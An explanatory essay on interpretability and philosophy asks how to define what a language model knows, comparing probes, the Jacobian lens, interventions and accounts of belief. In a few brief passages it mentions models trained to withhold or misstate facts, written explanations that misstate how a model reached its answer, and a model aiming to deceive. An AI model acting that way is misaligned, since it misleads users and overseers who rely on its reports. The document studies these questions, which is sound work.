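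For the 410-million-parameter model, Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on copies saved during training. The model began to succeed at around step 3,000, while a map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every step, including step zero. A linear map came close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and its accuracy followed the model's. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but they can't formally justify the preference. Linear maps also sometimes did better than the model, so they too may learn part of the task.

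The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and a researcher might never find one that works beyond her training data. The maps failed when the test prompts contained names absent from training. Held-out names are therefore a useful control, as held-out nouns were for probes of singular and plural.

### Eight ways to limit the decoder

The proposals below differ in whose algorithm turns the hidden state into an answer, and in what the researcher has to supply.

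| Decoder family | Whose algorithm | What the researcher supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | the researcher's | labelled examples and a layer |
| Probes of bounded size or description length | the researcher's | labelled examples, a layer and the bound |
| The output layer | the network's last step | the candidate answers |
| The remaining layers | the network's | a prompt in which the calculation continues |
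| The model's verbal report | the network's | the wording of a question |
| The network after light fine-tuning | the network's, as altered by further training | training examples and a number of steps |
| All polynomial-time decoders | that of anyone who could find one | only the limit on running time |
| The Jacobian lens | a linear average of the network's remaining layers | sample prompts that need no labels |

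**Linear probes** are attractive mainly because they are weak. Like a linear probe, the parts of a transformer begin by taking weighted sums of the numbers in a state, so the next layer can easily use a fact that a linear probe can read. But a network doesn't have to store everything in this form, and a linear probe misses an XOR that the next layer may compute every time. Linear probes can also overestimate what a network knows, since one on ELMo learned 71% of a set of random tags.

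**A bound on size or description length** allows a probe to compute an XOR but limits its complexity, so a probe that memorises a long list of tags uses more of the limit than one that finds a simple rule. However, some short programs are very capable. If an untrained network reads "418 × 73", its hidden state determines both numbers, and a program of a few hundred bits can multiply them. A bound tight enough to exclude that program might also exclude a decoder that reads a complicated but real feature of a trained network.

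**The output layer** needs no fitting, and training has already adapted the last hidden state to it, but that state mostly serves to choose the next token. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", their decoder for intermediate layers ranked "nine" highly at one depth and "seven" at a later one. In the last few layers it showed only the end of "crookedly". Someone using only the output layer would conclude that the model had done no arithmetic. The *logit lens* applies the output layer to earlier hidden states, but its results in the early layers are mostly uninterpretable.

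**The remaining layers** come closest to algorithmic knowledge, because they are the decoder the network itself uses. But the result then depends on the prompt. If the state comes from a text that never asks for the capital of Australia, the remaining layers continue that text and don't give the capital. A researcher could copy the state into another prompt that does ask, but the network may then answer from its weights instead of the copied state.

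**Verbal report** is how we usually find out what a person knows, and for most chatbot users it is the only test that matters. By this test, what a model knows depends on the wording of the question, on sampling, and on whether training has taught the model to withhold or misstate things. The test also misses anything the model can't describe. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, cite earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them.

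Light fine-tuning can correct a misplaced threshold or an unhelpful habit of answering, and it recovered most of the facts that unlearning methods had supposedly erased. But if the facts are connected, the training itself may supply the answers, so "light" must be defined. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the models that had memorised one biography per person still failed most questions after fine-tuning.

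**All polynomial-time decoders** form a family that doesn't depend on one design of computer. In 1965 Alan Cobham showed that a few simple rules generate exactly the functions computable in polynomial time. The rules start from operations such as addition and multiplication, and let us combine functions and repeat them a limited number of times. Aaronson uses this result to describe *knowing how*. A person can know how to multiply, and how to compute everything that follows from it under Cobham's rules, without knowing how to factor.

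Aaronson raises three objections to his own proposal, all of which apply to decoders. First, an efficient method may exist that nobody has found. Second, a single question belongs to many families of questions, some easy and some hard. It is hard to tell whether a large number is composite, but easy for 432,150 once one notices that it ends in zero. Third, a limit on how fast running time grows with problem size doesn't limit the time needed at any one size. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take 10⁶⁰ steps, which still counts as a constant because the board's size is fixed.

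A fourth problem arises for networks. If an efficient program can recover the prompt from the hidden state and work out the answer from the prompt, then under this family, an untrained network counts as knowing the answer as much as a trained one does. The complexity theorists excluded this case when they weakened the helper.

### Does the network use what the decoder reads?

Even with a probe, we can favour the network's own algorithm by requiring that the network use the information the probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) proposed *amnesic probing* to test this. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, deleted the direction it relied on from the hidden states, and repeated this with new probes until linear probes could no longer read the property. Then they ran the rest of the network and measured how much worse it predicted words. As a comparison,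 they deleted the same number of random directions. How well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the network needed it.

Deleting a property has drawbacks as a test. The deleted directions may also carry other information, and the drop in performance would then overstate how much the property matters. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can read, so the property may remain in another form that a later layer can use. The altered state may also be unlike any that the network normally produces, in which case we would learn little about the network's usual calculation from its behaviour.

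Later experiments therefore tended to change a property instead of erasing it. Ravfogel and colleagues, for example, altered how a model represents relative clauses and checked whether its verb forms changed. This gives a sharper prediction, because the output should move to one specific alternative. Sutter and colleagues studied the alignment maps used in this line of work and showed that a powerful enough map produces the predicted change even in an untrained network, so a successful intervention doesn't settle which decoder to use. An intervention is good evidence that the network uses a variable only when the map that locates the variable is itself restricted.

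### What the model could put into words

Gurnee and colleagues define a family through the network's own tendency to say things. Suppose we change one number in a hidden state slightly. The numbers in the final hidden states, at this position and later ones, then change a little too. The *Jacobian* is the table of these rates of change. It depends on the prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand prompts and all later positions. This gives one matrix J for each layer, and the *Jacobian lens* multiplies a hidden state h by it before applying the output layer:

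lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the matrix of the output layer, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the state would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, this is the logit lens. The *tuned lens* instead trains its matrix to predict the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip intermediate steps and jump to the answer.

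The lens uses no labels, so a researcher can't train it to detect the property she is looking for, but her choice of words to look up can still affect the result. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) starts from a fixed list of words to look up when it uses the lens to track concepts that the model Minerva-7B suppresses in its text.

The lens can also help test whether a model uses the information the lens finds. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the hidden state's components along the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with this kind of hidden step, the swap produced the answer that fits the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet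 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

They then compared these directions with an ordinary probe direction for the hidden step, computed from averages over prompts that imply the same concept. The part of the probe direction that a few lens directions could express held only 10–15% of its variance. Exchanging that part alone changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts. Exchanging the rest did so on 28%, and on only 6% when they prevented the change from spreading back into the lens directions. Most of what the probe detected therefore had little effect on this kind of reasoning.

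But the network doesn't need verbalizable content for everything. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish and used the lens's directions to replace "Spanish" with "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

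In another test, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines at about the right place, but the Jacobian lens showed no numbers. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed the answer. If we define what a network knows by what this lens shows, the model didn't know the line's length until someone asked, even though it had been using the length to break the lines.

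For recalling facts, at least, the lens doesn't reliably separate what a model has from what it lacks. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the verbalizable part of the state isn't involved in recalling simple facts, but the detailed results are mixed. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten strongest lens directions at each position over many layers, scores barely changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, scores fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

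The lens also covers only concepts that have a single token, and its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in prompts that asked for various facts about it. The swap worked least well for numbers, perhaps because the model does its arithmetic on small numbers elsewhere or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

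Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, replicated the main claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. In his part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, he calls the lens useful but limited, and he isn't convinced by every detail of the paper.

### When the prompt's grammar supplies the result

Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026), in *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, used the same lens on Qwen3.5-4B and found that most of their first results came from the wording of their prompts. They added up the probability the lens gave to words of support such as "true", refutation such as "false", and hedging such as "maybe". Each condition had 20 prompts.

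In one condition, an authoritative source stated a true fact, a weaker source denied it, and the prompt ended with "Therefore, the claim that … is". Words of refutation were 2,000 to 50,000 times as probable as in plain factual prompts, but this effect weakened towards the output, as if the model were suppressing the refutation. In another condition, a user stated a false belief and asked for the answer, and hedging words dominated.

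They then kept the wording and changed the content. Even when the weaker source agreed, the model gave the words of refutation 250 to 3,000 times as much probability as in the plain prompts, because "the claim is" makes a word like "true" or "false" likely regardless of the evidence. Hedging was just as strong when the user's belief was true. The model had not suppressed anything either, since it stated a verdict in 17 of 20 cases when they let it keep writing after the conflicting prompts.

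One measure survived, the difference between the log probabilities of refutation and support. Its sign correctly identified 18 of the 20 prompts with conflicting sources and 17 of 20 with agreeing ones. The disputed claims were true, though, and the model often called them false because the last source had denied them. The lens reflected the model's verdict, including its mistakes, as expected from a method built on what a model tends to say. The study covers one small model, made no interventions, and didn't compare the lens with a logit lens or a linear probe.

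### One family, a purpose or a curve

If one decoder family should define what a network knows, it should be the network's own algorithm. This fits the ordinary meaning of "know", since we don't say a person knows whatever someone else could work out from her brain. But a network doesn't have one fixed way of reading its states. The same swap of "Spanish" for "French" changed which author the network named but not the language it wrote in. So even this family gives a definite answer only once we specify the task, and the Jacobian lens, the best candidate for a general version, misses things the network clearly uses.

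Another answer is to choose the family according to the purpose of the question. A user deciding whether to trust a chatbot's replies needs to know what it will say. A company promising that its open model lacks dangerous facts has to consider everyone who might download it, so its family should include fine-tuning with as much data and computing power as an attacker could obtain. An auditor who suspects a model of hiding something can use probes and lenses, but she has to show that the answer comes from the model and not from these tools. Sutter and colleagues give roughly this advice. They think one must decide case by case, and they recommend linear maps only where there is reason to expect linear encoding. The objection is that purposes are vague, so they can exclude some families but can't settle whether a probe should have one layer or four.

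Instead of picking a single decoder size, researchers can test decoders of increasing complexity and report how much each one extracts. Sutter and colleagues' results for the 410-million-parameter model already take this form, with maps of different depths. Before training, a linear map did poorly and an eight-layer map was nearly perfect. After training, maps of one or two layers were perfect and the linear map came close. Testing only the eight-layer map would have shown no effect of training, but the full series shows that training allowed much shallower maps to read the variable.

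For independent facts such as the coin-tossed birthplaces, the curve can also separate the network's contribution from the decoder's. If the curve measures decoders by their length in bits, the network's contribution is only what the decoder saves beyond that length, as in the calculation with K^t, where a linear probe took more bits to describe than the whole list. A researcher can avoid subtracting the decoder's length by fitting the probe to some people and testing it on others, since the probe can't have stored answers that weren't in its training data.

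The curve has weaknesses of its own. Decoders differ in their length, their running time, the labelled examples they need and the work of finding them, and there is no agreed way to convert one requirement into another. A fine-tuned copy of the network and a linear probe may therefore rank differently depending on which requirements we count. Each point also reflects only the best decoder anyone has found within that resource limit, so a better one can raise the curve later. Two networks' curves can cross, with one network giving more information under a tight limit and the other under a looser one, and then the curves alone don't determine which network knows more.

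We think the curve and the purpose work best together. The researcher should report several points on the curve, including the network's own answers, and repeat the measurements on an untrained copy. Her purpose then determines how powerful a decoder to allow, and readers with a different purpose can use a different point. If she wants to say what the network itself can do with a fact, she should look first at its own answers and at interventions with a restricted map. To claim that nobody can extract the fact, she needs results from the most powerful decoders on the curve, and even then a failure shows only that the decoders she tried could not extract it.

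## Is extractable information the same as knowledge?

Suppose researchers have agreed on a decoder, and it reads the right answer from a network. Philosophers still disagree about whether the network then *knows* the answer. Three cases bring out the differences between their views:

- Ines can multiply on paper but has never worked out 418 × 73. She would need two minutes to find that it is 30,514.
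- A program stores the capital of every country in an encrypted table. It doesn't have the key, so it answers every question with "I don't know".
- A language model tries a question about a company 1,000 times and never names the right one. A probe on its hidden states ranks the right company above all the wrong ones that the model named.

Someone with a pencil, the key or the probe can get the right answer in each case.

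### Information that can guide action

According to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge goes to the fridge when she wants beer. To know whether something is so is to be able to make one's actions depend on whether it is so. Soysal explains that the information must be available to guide action, but the agent need not ever have accessed it, so on Soysal's view someone can already know the sum of 19,822 and 2. But Stalnaker also accepts that, because our computing power is limited, we can know a fact and still be unable to act on its consequences.

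Information can be available for one purpose and not for another. Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and information access* (2019) gives the example of phone books sorted by number, which hackers prized in the early 1980s. An ordinary phone book has the same listings, but finding out who has a given number means reading hundreds of pages. Human memory can work the same way. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack says at once that she is his neighbour in apartment 23-H, but he can't answer when asked for the name of the person in 23-H. GPT-4 had a similar problem when it could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not name her son.

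If we say simply that Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, he should be able to answer both questions, and if we say that he doesn't, he should be able to answer neither. Elga and Rayo therefore describe an agent by an *access table*, which lists the information the agent can use immediately in each *elicitation condition*, a kind of situation in which it has to choose or answer. The agent need not have stored the information ready-made. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with book buyers, who may not care whether a shop has a book in stock or prints it on demand, as long as it arrives quickly.

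Elga and Rayo deny that an agent believes whatever it can access in at least one condition. As a rough guide, they ascribe a belief only if the access table predicts enough of the behaviour that people would normally expect of someone who holds it. They don't say how much is enough, and they doubt that any simple rule could. Someone also has to choose the conditions. If they are too broad, the table can't separate Jack's two questions, and if they are too narrow, it becomes a list of everything he would do and explains little. This is a difficulty for language models, since every wording of a question could be a separate condition.

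Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, apply the idea to rational choice. In their example, Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds, but he has left the answer on a note within reach. Watson should obviously read the note. But standard decision theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it treats Watson as already certain of the answer and sees no benefit in reading it. Elga and Rayo instead give an agent separate probabilities for each condition, and the agent acts on the ones for its current condition.

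In a 2026 blog post, Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that the problem in such cases is access, not ignorance. He doesn't think impossible worlds, which Soysal uses, help here. A chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate doesn't seem to be imagining an impossible position in which the move was safe. Schwarz thinks models like Elga and Rayo's are more promising, though he considers them crude simplifications.

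### Believing and being ready to believe

One could also say that Jack has no belief about 23-H until someone mentions Beatrice Ogden. Elga and Rayo compare this proposal with Robert Audi's 1994 paper *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe*. A *dispositional belief* is one that a person already has but isn't thinking about, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. A *disposition to believe* is only a readiness to form a belief. By this distinction, someone who has never thought about 19,822 + 2 may have only a disposition to believe that it is 19,824.

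Elga and Rayo object that something in Jack's mind must explain why he answers so quickly. Even if we call it a memory that becomes a belief when he recalls it, we still have to specify which questions bring back which memories, as an access table does. Their reply works for Jack, but it leaves open whether it matters that an agent stores an answer rather than computing it on demand. Audi's distinction depends on that difference, which Elga and Rayo deliberately leave out of their tables.

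### What knowledge needs besides belief

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. In their versions, a model "believes" a statement p if it is much more confident of p than of the alternatives.

| Idea, and the philosopher they take it from | A model knows p if |
|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | p is true, and the model believes p, everything that follows from p, and nothing that contradicts it |
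| Justified true belief (Nozick) | p is true, and the model believes it and has a justification, such as a rationale it can give |
| Knowledge as a basic notion (Williamson) | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | p is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth |
| Useful belief (Austin) | the model probably believes p and its relevant consequences, and these are probably true |

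When asked about platypuses, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered that they are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. The last two answers together imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so by the true-belief definition the model doesn't know that they are. By the justified-belief definition it does know this, because it gave a correct explanation when asked to go step by step. It also knows this by the useful-belief definition, since "mammals don't lay eggs" is right in most cases.

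The true-belief version is too strict for people as well. A biology teacher might say that mammals don't lay eggs, forgetting the exceptions. Read literally, the definition also requires a knower to believe every consequence of p, which brings back logical omniscience. The justified-belief test is too lenient, because an explanation that a model writes on request may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, cites evidence that models' written reasoning often misstates why they said something.

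Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. When asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. Asked about models in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said they could know things. Both groups liked the virtue definition, which is the hardest of the five to test because there is no agreed way to tell whether a model aims at the truth. The survey predates today's models, and because it records opinions about the word, it isn't evidence about any network.

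### Standards for a belief inside a network

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when something that a probe finds in a language model deserves to be called a belief. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on it. Economists, for instance, can pay a person according to the accuracy of her forecasts, which gives her a reason to state her real degrees of belief, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

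- *Accuracy*: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: they are roughly consistent with one another, survive rewording, and extend to combinations such as "A and B".
- *Uniformity*: the same decoder works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

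Neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough to show that a probe has found a model's beliefs. Probes trained for accuracy failed on negated statements, and probes trained for consistency picked up features unrelated to truth. Uniformity, meaning that a model represents truth the same way across subjects, would let a researcher decode beliefs on subjects where she doesn't know the answers. But one study found different truth directions for plain and negated statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein require it for practical reasons. A model could track truth differently for each subject, but its beliefs would then be hard to find.

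Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it and observing the output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, and a researcher shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false. If the model then recommends a newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation. However, how an agent acts on a belief also depends on its goals. A model that tries to inform and one that tries to deceive both benefit from true beliefs, but they behave differently. We would need to know more about how models decide what to write before we could test use in general.

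### What the network does with a content

A probe can show that a hidden state encodes a statement without showing how the network uses it. Chalmers argues that we also need to know the system's *attitude* to the statement, such as belief, desire or supposition. It matters whether a system believes that a war has started or aims to start one. Similarly, if a user writes, "Imagine that Sydney were the capital of Australia," a probe may read "Sydney is the capital" from the hidden state, though the network treats it only as a supposition.

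Chalmers also distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at a given moment and would be in a network's activations, from *dispositional* ones, which are usually inactive but can become active and would be in its weights. A probe on hidden states therefore mainly tests what is active.

Theories of what a mental state represents mostly rely on two principles, which Chalmers calls information and use. Under the information principle, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, and under the use principle, it represents whatever it steers the system's behaviour toward. Few philosophers think either is enough alone. Probes provide evidence of information, and interventions provide evidence of use. Chalmers describes researchers who altered a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it, but the prompt "Rome has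 a tower called" still didn't produce "The Eiffel Tower", so the change affected some uses of the fact and not others.

Some people reject the question. In 2022 Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and they track the truth about many things because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. The reply shows that a predictor *could* track the truth, but we still need evidence that a particular model does. Chalmers adds that developers now usually train models further to give true answers, and that researchers can avoid the dispute by using less demanding notions. For example, we can say that a thermostat represents the temperature and has a target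 without deciding whether it has a mind.

### The three cases

By most of these accounts, Ines doesn't yet know the product. She can't act on it now, so it isn't available in Stalnaker's sense, and her access table has no entry for that question until she does the calculation. Elga and Rayo doubt that solving such a puzzle gives a person new information. They think it makes information she already had accessible for a new purpose. This describes recalling a forgotten word better than calculating a product, and *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes divided memory from processing what one represents. By Audi's distinction, Ines has only a disposition to believe. She also fails Fierro and colleagues' belief conditions, because she isn't confident of any number. Under their strict true-belief definition, she doesn't even know the arithmetic from which the product follows.

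Chalmers's account gives a less definite answer. He grants that someone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so some unconsidered consequences count as beliefs, but he doesn't say how hard a consequence may be to work out. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards apply only once there is something to decode, so they wouldn't apply to a language model in Ines's position, which would have a way to compute the product but no state that represents it.

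The program with the encrypted table can't act on any of its answers, so it has no knowledge on Stalnaker's account. Suppose it would decrypt the table for any user who typed in the key. It could then access every answer in one condition, when the user supplies the key, and if access in one condition were enough for belief, it would believe them all. Elga and Rayo avoid this result by requiring enough of the expected behaviour, which the program doesn't show because it fails every ordinary question. It also has no beliefs in Audi's sense, since it can't bring any answer to mind by itself. It isn't confident of any capital either, which rules out all of Fierro and colleagues' definitions except the knowledge bank, and whether it meets that one depends on what "in" the bank means. They describe the bank as a store from which one can extract statements, and the program can't extract any without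 the key.

An auditor with the key could build a decoder for the table that is perfectly accurate, coherent and uniform. It would fail the criterion of use, because she could change every entry in the table and the program would still say "I don't know". The table satisfies Chalmers's principle of information but not his principle of use. A definition of knowledge that required only a successful decoder would imply that the program knows every capital.

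The accounts disagree most about the model with the unsaid answer, because the verdict depends on more than the probe's ranking. For Stalnaker, the ranking has to make a difference to something the model can do. For Elga and Rayo, one has to test each condition, since the model might fail to name the company when asked and still pick it from a list. Gemma didn't manage this with the Volvo B58. When it judged proposed answers, it gave "BMW Group" the same score as "Volvo Buses". If the model names the right company after reasoning, Audi's question is whether it recalled a stored fact or worked out a new one.

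Fierro and colleagues' test of belief gives opposite results depending on whether confidence is measured from the model's samples, which favour wrong companies, or from the probe, which favours the right one. Herrmann and Levinstein would count the probe's success toward accuracy, one of their four standards, and ask for evidence of the other three. Lu and colleagues tested one of those three, use, on a grammar task. Adding their probe's direction to a small model's hidden states corrected none of its wrong answers. For Chalmers, a probe gives evidence that a model has information but not that the model uses it. If the model's answers change with the wording, he suggests treating it like a person who is *in between* believing and not believing. Shanahan would deny that the model has knowledge even if it passed all these tests, because his argument rests on what the model was trained to do.

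### What a knowledge claim has to specify

The claim that a network knows something becomes testable once the speaker specifies the decoder that reads the answer, the decoder's budget, the questions the claim covers, the baseline to beat, and how the information affects the network's behaviour. The table lists these for one result from He and colleagues and one from Gurnee and colleagues.

| To specify | Pythia-6.9B, after 512 training steps, knows whether a subject is singular or plural | Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows that the animal that spins webs is a spider |
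|---|---|---|
| Decoder | A linear probe on the last hidden state | The Jacobian lens at intermediate layers |
| Budget | Labels for four fifths of 320 prompts | 1,000 prompts without labels |
| Range of questions | Similar prompts with new subject nouns | 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step |
| Baseline | The probe is right 93% of the time, and 60% on an untrained copy | On 90 prompts, swapping the part of a probe's direction that the lens can express changed 61% of answers as predicted, and swapping the rest changed 28% |
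| Effect on behaviour | None shown: the model preferred the right verb half the time | Swapping the concept changed the answer as predicted on 70% of prompts |

Each item rules out a different mistake. Without a stated range, we can't distinguish a probe that has memorised which verbs behave like "promise" from one that can identify who is to leave. Without a budget, an eight-layer map can find almost any algorithm in an untrained network. Without a baseline, we can mistake a comparison of two numbers made by the probe for one made by the network. Without the effect on behaviour, the encrypted table would meet the remaining requirements.

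Each item also includes the results that would refute its claim. The claim about Pythia would fail if a probe on the untrained copy were just as accurate, or if the accuracy disappeared with new nouns. The claim about Claude would fail if swapping unrelated directions changed the answers just as often.

Two people can accept every entry in the table and still disagree about what counts as knowledge. Someone who follows Stalnaker would look mainly at the last row and accept the claim about Claude, at least for prompts of this kind, but not the one about Pythia. Someone who thinks knowledge requires justification would want to know why the network associates webs with spiders, which might mean tracing the association back to the training text.
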